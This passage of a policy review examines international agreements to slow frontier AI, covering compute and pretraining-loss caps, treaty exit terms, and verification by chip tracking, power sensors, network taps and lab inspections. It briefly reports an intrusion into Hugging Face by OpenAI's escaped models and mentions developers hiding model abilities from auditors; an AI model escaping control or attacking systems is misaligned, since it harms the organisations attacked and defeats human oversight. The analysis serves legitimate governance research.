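Scher and colleagues think such a ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This argument is getting weaker as AI systems take over more of the research. McCandlish expects that these systems could speed up progress even if training runs barely grow. Researchers could also run small experiments without reporting them, since the draft does not cover runs below 10²² FLOP.

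The low cap might itself slow progress, however. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many training methods help large runs much more than small ones. In its hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers limited to small runs could easily overlook such a method, and would benefit less from it if they found it. Estimates based on frontier models may therefore overstate how quickly better training methods would make a low cap ineffective. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody has measured progress under a cap.

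Even a successful ban could not rule out sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That equals about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A new method that needed far less compute than current ones could make the compute thresholds irrelevant.

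### Limiting what models can do

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities than its compute, but nobody can reliably predict those capabilities before training. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen, might help. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use it to compare their models.

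A model's loss on a test text is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln(2), or about 0.69. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss on OpenAI's test text reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete safety milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full passage.

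Such limits would need to be ready early. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old rate but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

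A limit on loss also has technical problems. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its average loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 per token and the one that splits it into 1,400 scores 0.50. Developers could fix this by agreeing on a test text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

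Cheating is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss on any normal text, yet could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones exist. To catch them, auditors would have to examine the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

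The most serious gap in a limit on pretraining loss is that it doesn't cover post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have blocked the larger GPT-4.5 but little else that OpenAI released in that period. Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good results and which has its own safety problems.

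Tests of finished models detect these gains. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed. But developers can run such tests only once a model exists, which may be too late for the most dangerous models.

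Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, because developers could start with a simple standard and improve it. They would also restrict research into better pretraining methods. Otherwise, companies could accumulate improvements they are not allowed to use. Others might steal these improvements, or the companies might apply them all at once when the limit ends.

### Narrower limits

An agreement could leave most training unrestricted and cover only the work that most worries its supporters. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) argues that AI systems must not improve themselves without human oversight, so one option is to limit automated AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes tracking how much research AI systems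 perform, how well people oversee them and how the company allocates its compute. An agreement could, for instance, cap the compute a company gives to AI systems that design and run their own experiments.

Such a rule would address the algorithmic progress that makes compute thresholds outdated, and it would not affect a hospital that trains a model to read scans. But its scope depends on what counts as automated research. An AI system that writes 90 percent of the code for a human's experiment is doing something very different from one that chooses the experiment. Companies could also quickly return the compute to AI research once the rule ended or if they decided to break it.

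An agreement that limited only post-training would leave companies free to train larger base models, and one that limited only pretraining might come too late. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training could turn today's base models into AI researchers better than any human. Those systems could then find ways around the pretraining limit. These gaps are a reason to limit both, as Scher and colleagues do.

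A third option is to let development continue until an agreed warning sign appears. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives several examples, including AI systems that can copy themselves without help, do a large fraction of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. This would be the easiest kind of limit to accept, because it restricts nobody until the sign appears. However, nobody has defined such signs precisely enough to stop companies from gaming the tests.

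Scher and colleagues also object that a warning might come only after someone has trained a dangerous model. For example, the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models would arguably have met a condition about cyberattacks, but by then the models already existed.

### Binding companies through national law

A treaty binds governments, so each would need national rules to bind its companies. The draft treaty would require every member to stop companies within its jurisdiction from exceeding the thresholds.

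The US proposal closest to this is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government block dangerous models and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to others, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would give it a legal basis for carrying out a pacing agreement.

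The draft would still need an accepted way to measure that growth, and loss and test scores give different estimates for the past few years. Most of its provisions would also take effect only 18 months after the law passed. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of about 15 over those 18 months, so a number written into the law could be badly out of date by then.

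Companies that favor pacing do not necessarily favor strong laws. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in the House of Representatives. Hashim thought the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's Altman has suggested discussing loss limits under a White House accord in which laboratories agreed to develop safety standards. That could happen sooner than legislation, but companies can more easily change standards they write themselves.

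### How the limits would end

Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their possible conditions for ending the limits include years of success in solving safety problems, a consensus that the safety methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. These conditions match the purpose of the agreement, but rival governments could argue for years about whether the world had met them.

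Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when limits should end. Finke examined eight, on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defenses, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None lists criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early. START, the 1991 US-Soviet nuclear arms treaty, was to run for 15 years and let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the treaty that limited missile defenses.

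Finke compares ways to decide when to relax an AI agreement by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easy they are to verify, how much freedom they leave governments and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations reflects the danger most accurately, but is harder to verify. An absence of AI accidents is easy to check, but it is weak evidence about the safety of more powerful systems that nobody has been allowed to build.

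Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organization to work out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This is more realistic than settling everything at the start, but it gives a lot of power to a government that wants the limits to end, because that government could reject every proposal and then refuse an extension.

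A member could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months. The other members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. A training run can take only weeks, so the notice would also give them some warning before a departing member could legally finish a large one.

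If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a result that needs 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of an agreement would need only about 4 × 10²² FLOP five years later. The agreement would therefore become considerably looser unless its members kept lowering the compute cap.

Ending the limits could be dangerous if companies had accumulated better methods and chips while they waited. Larsen and colleagues argue that the delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Finke proposes raising the compute limit in steps to reduce the danger.

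## Checking chips and data centers

A limit on training works only if rivals can check each other's claims to have stayed within it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP per training run. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, so inspectors could not rely only on states' declarations of their training runs. They would have to find the chips and establish what they had been used for.

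In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that the state did the computing it declared, that this computing followed the rules, that the declared data centers did nothing else, and that the state has no large undeclared stock of chips. A state that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check. If inspectors would notice a banned run at a declared site 95 percent of the time but find a hidden site only 40 percent of the time, they would have a 40 percent chance of catching a careful cheater.

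### How many chips a banned run needs

At 40 percent of its peak speed, an Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which gives the following times.

| Number of chips | Time for 10²² FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 80 | 4 days | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The draft treaty limits clusters outside monitored sites to 16 H100s. A cluster that size would reach the compute cap in two years only if every chip ran constantly at its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, so five years is more realistic. At that slower rate, reaching the cap in one year would take about 80 chips, so the limit looks cautious.

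That margin will shrink as training methods improve. If efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, then after about 11 months, 16 chips will be able to do work that takes 80 today. Sixteen chips can also exceed the draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks, so inspectors would probably miss many small runs that developers were supposed to report.

A limit on the size of each cluster also works only if nobody can combine clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips contain about 1,000 chips, enough to complete a banned training run in a month if the clusters could work together efficiently. Developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, so an agreement would have to limit the total number of undeclared chips as well as the number in one place.

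Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips would complete about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, four times the draft treaty's cap. Checking smaller activities would require more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computing. Their fairly hopeful conclusions may therefore apply better to an agreement with a cap of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP than to the draft treaty.

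### Finding and counting the chips

A state can look for large data centers without its rival's help. A data center with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, so it needs a big grid connection and gives off a lot of heat. Satellites can photograph the construction site and cooling equipment, and infrared images can show the heat. But 16 chips are much harder to detect because they use only about as much power as three electric cars charging at home. Even a larger facility could be hidden underground or inside a building that appears to have another purpose.

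*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates these outside observations from methods that need the suspected state's permission and from methods that depend on rules for the hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would rely mostly on tracking chips. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas a state could put a data center almost anywhere.

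Inspectors would record the chips as they left the factory, compare those records with sales and the list of declared sites, and visit the sites to count the chips. Security cameras would show whether anyone removed chips between visits. Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would look for them with supply records, mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence work, tips from employees and short-notice inspections of suspicious buildings.

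The chip count has to be very accurate. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about half a million H100s in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. If inspectors had records of 2 million chips and 0.1 percent were missing, those 2,000 chips could complete a banned run in about two weeks.

Inspectors can detect missing chips without checking every chip, by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and inspectors ask for n of them, the chance that they ask for at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When 0.1 percent are missing, asking for 3,000 chips gives a 95 percent chance of detection. If only 80 chips are missing, inspectors need to ask for about 75,000 for the same chance, which is a lot of work but not unreasonable.

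Random checks can reveal that recorded chips are missing, but they can't detect chips that were never recorded. Since China makes its own AI chips, the United States would need reliable production figures from Chinese factories, and China would want the same from Nvidia and its suppliers. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, with random inspections along the way, but no such system covers the world's AI chips today.

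Chips might eventually report their own location. Several servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometers away. Scher and Thiergart think this method probably requires better security than chips have now. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

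### Six ways to learn what chips have done

Inspectors who have counted the chips at a site still don't know whether the chips were used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three based on equipment and three on people. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks by itself.

One layer of verification relies on security features inside the chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then produce a signed certificate recording which code and data the chip used, and inspectors could check whether the certificates accounted for all of the chip's working time. No method outside the chip can give such a complete picture. But this method requires the chip to resist tampering by the state that owns it, and possibly by the company that designed it. Intel reported that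 in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Companies often cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip.

A more ambitious version would also deal with hidden data centers by making chips slow down or stop unless they regularly received a new license. A hidden cluster would then soon become useless. But whoever controlled the licenses could also shut down a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown, which would make abuse less likely but might not be enough to reassure a government that worries about war.

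The next layer is network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips that answer questions mostly exchange other data, so inspectors could compare the traffic with what the operator declared. They would learn the most from links between individual chips, but these are hard to tap because they carry terabytes per second and manufacturers build some of them into the same package as the chip. Links between servers are easier to tap but reveal less. Even there, a tap recording 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody has yet found a way to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

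The physical-sensor layer relies on an accounting argument. Inspectors first check a random sample of the declared work by rerunning it on computers they trust. For training, they might start from a saved copy of the model's weights, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy. For ordinary use, they might check that the declared model produces the recorded answers. Tiny rounding differences can change the results, so the comparison needs some tolerance, and researchers still lack reliable tests to catch records designed to pass the comparison.

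Sensors that measure electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic signals then help inspectors estimate how much work the chips did in total. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. If the operator can account for 95 percent of the month's chip-hours, the remaining 360,000 are too few for a banned run. After two such months, however, the unexplained hours would total 720,000, which is enough for one.

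At a site with 100,000 chips, a run that exceeds the cap would need just 1 percent of one month's computing capacity. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that outside measurements are imprecise and work best when a relatively small amount of unexplained computing is acceptable. For large sites, accounting would work much better with a higher cap. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take nearly all the capacity of a 100,000-chip site for a month and would be hard to overlook.

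The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programs give employees a safe and confidential way to report violations. In interviews, employees might reveal a violation unintentionally, for example by contradicting each other. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages or break into computer systems without the other government's permission. All three methods have long histories in other fields and need no new hardware, but nobody can say how reliably they would expose a secret training run.

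They work best when a violation involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. A government could use a smaller, carefully selected group for a secret project. AI systems that do research also reduce the number of people who know about the work, although someone still has to build and maintain the data center.

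Overlap matters because every layer has known weaknesses. If two independent layers each have a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, together they have a 75 percent chance. In the earlier example, where a state gains 10 by cheating and loses 5 if caught, the chance of detection had to exceed 67 percent to deter cheating, so two such layers would be enough but one would not. The layers can also protect each other. For example, someone who secretly alters a chip's design needs help from engineers, any of whom might reveal the change.

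But this calculation fails if the same trick defeats both layers. Adding a network tap to a power meter gives little extra assurance if a guard lets the same team tamper with both. Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, but governments would need skilled teams to try to defeat them to find out how independent they are.

### The 2026 tests of sensors

The sensor layer has advanced the most in the past year. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) showed that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in what the operator declared as ordinary use. Chips training a model together repeat the same sequence of steps, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The detector searches noisy measurements for this rhythm. It still worked against many attempts to hide the training, though one method weakened it.

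The meter caught most of the disguised runs within a day. That would be early enough to stop a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips, which would still have four weeks to go. With 100,000 chips, the same run could be over before the alarm, so inspectors would be too late to stop it and would know only that someone had probably trained a banned model.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), a researcher measured the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use of AI models, other kinds of computing, and training hidden in ordinary use. Amodo Design, a company that builds verification tools, supplied the chip and the sensors. The equipment therefore exists, but measuring a single chip in a laboratory is much easier than monitoring a full data center run by an uncooperative government.

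Some of these ideas come from computer security. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites work on detecting hidden cryptocurrency mining from the magnetic signals that graphics chips give off. But a state is a more capable opponent than a criminal who hijacks someone's computer. It could spend years looking for ways around a published detector, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of the tests secret.

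False alarms could also become a serious problem. A site with 100,000 chips might have 12,500 servers. If each server caused one false alarm a year, inspectors would have to deal with 34 a day. Baker and colleagues propose responding to a doubtful finding in steps. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. This is sensible, but a short training run might end before inspectors finish these steps.

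### A data center that both sides trust

Re-running a rival's work normally requires access to its models and data, which no government or company wants to hand over. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a way around this. They deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can split training among many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and militaries use AI for secret work that a treaty might also cover.

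Their proposal relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that a computer calculates from data. The string does not reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can repeat the calculation and check whether the strings match. One common method turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string, and changing a single letter produces a very different string.

Suppose a data center claims that it spent Tuesday answering customers' questions with an approved model. Simple, single-purpose devices in its network produce commitments for all the traffic as it passes. Inspectors later choose some moments at random, and the operator encrypts the original data from those moments and sends it to a neutral data center that both governments have helped to build and secure. Computers there check whether the data matches the commitments and whether the work followed the rules. Only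 the result leaves the building, which keeps the model secret from the inspectors and their secret tests hidden from the operator.

Commitments also reduce how much data a recording device has to store. A link running at 100 gigabytes per second carries 8.6 million gigabytes a day, but a device that made one 256-bit commitment for each gigabyte would store less than 0.3 gigabytes a day. The operator would still have to keep the original data, or be able to recreate it, until the inspectors had chosen their samples.

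Harack and colleagues describe a design that replaces the network devices with confidential computing, a security feature of some leading AI chips. The feature lets two parties agree on a program, run it on private data and see only the output. According to Lawfare, this suits rivals because one side can be sure that the right program ran on the right data without seeing the data. In an early pilot, the UK AI Security Institute used the technology to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. The two designs could run side by side, so that a flaw in the chips would not ruin the whole system.

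Harack and colleagues see a practical advantage in separate network devices. These don't have to be as fast as AI chips, so the two countries could make them together in older factories and inspect them thoroughly. Nobody can fully inspect an advanced AI chip without destroying it. The devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside AI chips would take several years to design and spread.

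The neutral data center is probably the harder part. It would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets and would have to withstand their intelligence services. Harack and colleagues say that a realistic plan for building one still needs research. They conclude that states could not verify rules on computing in data centers today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They are much less optimistic about AI in weapons, where governments are unlikely to accept detailed checks even then.

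*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes devices that would record a fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster, at the point where the data center connects to the outside world. A small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration in a few months. The design does not address undeclared chips, so an agreement would also need a reliable count of chips.

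The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that combines network taps with random checks in rooms that have no outside connection. Several different kinds of computers would repeat each calculation, so one compromised machine could not decide the result. The system would also wipe the chips' memory. Baker and colleagues describe a related test in which inspectors fill a cluster's memory with random data and ask for it back. If the cluster can return all of it, that memory has no room left for a hidden model. Amodo Design has published a first test of memory wiping.

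Data centers send much of their data as light through glass fibers, and a tap can divert part of that light. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya points out that the remaining signal might be too weak without amplification, and that manufacturers would have to make enough secure taps in time. nacicankaya proposes starting with a pilot at a site that only runs finished models.

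*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is less optimistic, reporting that as of April, meters inside chips, cryptographic proof that training followed the rules, and privacy-preserving checks were not yet good enough for governance. The later sensor tests narrow this gap only slightly.

### A joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers

Even good equipment is useless for a treaty if one side suspects that the other has hidden something in it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the two countries develop verification tools in a way that both can trust. The paper is also notable for having both Chinese and Western authors. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organizes international talks on AI safety, published it on November 24.

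Verification would begin by turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. "Develop AI safely" is too vague, but "no run above 10²⁴ FLOP took place at this site in October" is specific enough. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives other examples, such as a claim that the model running at a site has passed certain tests. Amodo wants governments to say soon which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

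Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The methods already described fit these categories fairly well. Inspectors and interviews provide oversight of the people and organizations involved. Cryptographic commitments and repeated calculations offer proof that a result came from the declared work. Tracked chips, network taps and sensors would be the infrastructure. To check the claim about October, inspectors could visit the site and question its staff, a neutral data center could re-run samples of the declared work, and power meters could show whether the chips had done anything else.

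Each approach requires a different kind of trust. Oversight requires a government to let foreigners in, proof requires it to trust the mathematics and the computers that carry it out, and infrastructure requires it to trust equipment that stays in place when no inspector is present. A government that refuses one of these might accept another. Shih and colleagues stress that some methods are more mature than others and that workable arrangements will need more testing and more discussion with officials and companies.

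### Years of research or physical access

Scher and Thiergart write that most verification methods need years of research before anyone can use them, but that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Both claims can be true because the methods are at very different stages of development.

| Method | Status in late 2026 | Estimated time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Available | Could start at once if states allowed access |
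| Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence | Used in other fields | Little preparation |
| Confidential computing | Exists on some chips, but probably breakable | Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion |
| New security features inside AI chips | Proposed | Several years |
| Power and current sensors | Tested | Millions of devices for one sensor per chip |
| Network taps | Designed in part | Months for a demonstration |
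| Secure processors added to existing chips | In research | Less than two years to design and test one version |
| Neutral data center | Proposed | Part of a five-year effort |

Some checks need only simple equipment. Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about bandwidth limits, which restrict how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow connection to the rest of the data center. Inspectors could examine the cables and leave cameras behind without needing to see any code.

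The limit works because training across many groups requires much more communication than answering questions. An update for a model with 100 billion weights is about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending one update over a connection that carries one megabyte per second would take more than two days, and training requires many thousands of updates. The same connection could easily carry the text of 100,000 tokens per second. Better methods of distributed training would reduce the difference, so the limit would need a generous safety margin.

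However, at the useful speed assumed here, a group of 128 chips working alone could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. Enforcing the draft treaty's cap would therefore require smaller groups or regular checks in addition to bandwidth limits. Bandwidth limits would work much better against a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take one group more than 60 years.

An inspector with physical access can count chips, follow cables and install a camera, but cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a model. Access is therefore most useful for checking simple rules, such as a limit on how many chips may be connected, and less useful for rules about how a developer may train a model. Frequent visits also worsen the conflict between transparency and security. If a government refuses access, its rival has to rely on satellites and spies.

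Scher and Thiergart think that, with strong political will, states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. This sounds more optimistic than Harack and colleagues' five years, but they want detailed rules and strong protection for secrets. The draft treaty starts with the more intrusive option of giving inspectors continuous access to the chips, though better devices would later reduce the need for inspectors.

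Research could shorten the wait, but it has received little funding. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one important approach, secure hardware attached to AI chips. Funders announced another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider group of hardware methods. By comparison, replacing insecure chips might cost $120 billion.

Even perfect monitoring would not stop a government from openly breaking the agreement. A state that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and one of 10²⁶ in about a month. Scher and colleagues considered proposing that countries dismantle their chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to let countries keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and accepted that other countries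 would have less time to respond to a violation.

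## Checking laboratories and research

A government could account for every chip on its territory and still end up with much better AI, because developers also improve models through better training methods, better data and more post-training, none of which requires a new data center. According to Lorica, much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much developers can gain without more compute. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, that is a 44-fold improvement in six years. The largest run used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 can do in about seven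 hours. The gains may differ for large models, but an inspector who only counted chips would not have detected them.

Automated AI research makes research harder to check, because an inspector who knows that a chip is running a finished model still doesn't know whether the model is being used to serve customers or to develop the next model.

### Whole-lab inspection

In August, Choussat and Khoja argued in AI Frontiers that the simplest solution is to put inspectors from the United States and China inside the leading AI companies of both countries. They call this whole-lab inspection. The inspectors could visit offices and data centers, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing. They would see about as much as a company's head of security, but could not change anything.

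Inspectors could then check compliance with rules that sensors cannot monitor. To limit automated AI research, they would check the purpose of the jobs that use the most compute. They could also enforce limits on how long AI agents work without supervision. To limit post-training, they would compare a model's abilities before and after training, and check which skills the training data targets. An agreement could, for example, allow training for medicine but forbid training that makes a model more capable in general.

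Companies have started to let in outsiders on a smaller scale. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened much earlier in development. Unlike these evaluators, a rival government's inspectors would not be there at the company's invitation.

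*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an auditor might check a limit on the share of compute that goes to making AI more capable. Each company would log its computing jobs, sort them into capabilities work and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In one example, the limit reduces the share of capabilities work from 66 to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

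If an audit left 6 percent of a company's compute unaccounted for, the auditor could still easily tell a 20 percent share from a 66 percent share. But at a company with 100,000 H100s, that 6 percent would be 6,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five days. The method is therefore better suited to checking a general slowdown than a strict cap on training runs.

Companies would also argue about what counts as capabilities work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might be safety work, but it also improves the product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little.

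### Does it need new technology?

Choussat and Khoja say that whole-lab inspection needs no new inventions. This is true of access, since AI companies already log their experiments and most, according to the article, record employees' screens and keystrokes, but making sense of all these records is harder.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, a single incident at a cooperating company, gives an idea of how much work checking can involve. The AI agents involved left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). If the average was one million tokens, someone reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need more than 30 working years to read them. METR used AI for much of the analysis and spent roughly $400,000 on it, but still had doubts about its AI reviewers' reliability.

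Choussat and Khoja also expect inspectors to use AI, either the company's own agents or outside systems that the inspectors trust. The company's agents are a poor choice if the company is under suspicion. Outside systems would be better, but both governments would have to trust them, and nobody has built a system that meets that standard.

The tests for post-training are also getting less dependable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Inspectors could start work without new technology, but they would probably need it to keep up.

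### What a rival would learn

Choussat and Khoja's most doubtful premise is that inspections would do little harm because states can already steal the companies' secrets. Scher (2026) partly agrees in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, arguing that corporate security is unlikely to keep out a well-resourced state and that many important methods are small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect.

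But stolen secrets may be out of date. Suppose a spy usually gets hold of a new method after six months, and training efficiency improves sixfold a year. The spy's government would be behind in efficiency by a factor of about 2.4. An inspector could see the method on the day a researcher wrote it down, and could also see which experiments had failed, so the rival wouldn't have to repeat them.

If one country learns the other's new methods, this matters less while both keep the agreement, because neither is allowed to use those methods in a large training run. But if the agreement collapses, the country that was behind could start racing with its rival's best methods, and might need only 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have needed.

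Inspectors would also learn how a company protects its weights, which would make the weights easier to steal. They might see customers' data too, and a hospital or bank that uses the company's services has not agreed to show its records to a foreign government. Choussat and Khoja are right that secrets would not be perfectly safe without inspections, but that doesn't mean inspections would add little risk.

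### Missiles and algorithms

Choussat and Khoja compare whole-lab inspection to nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for decades. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

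The first inspections took 60 days in the summer of 1988. American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after arriving in the country, and the hosts then had nine hours to take them there. Special teams measured and weighed a sample of each type of missile so later inspectors would know what to look for.

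The START treaties covered long-range nuclear weapons. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) compares START I with its successor, New START.

| | INF | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors counted | Missiles, launchers and related equipment | Missiles and bombers, with an assumed number of warheads for each type | Tagged missiles and bombers, and the actual warheads on selected missiles |
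| Short-notice inspections per year | Up to 20 at first | 28 | 18 |
| Soviet or Russian sites | 129 | About 70 | 35 |
| Why inspections ended | Inspection rights ended in 2001 | Treaty expired in 2009 | Russia stopped them in 2022 |

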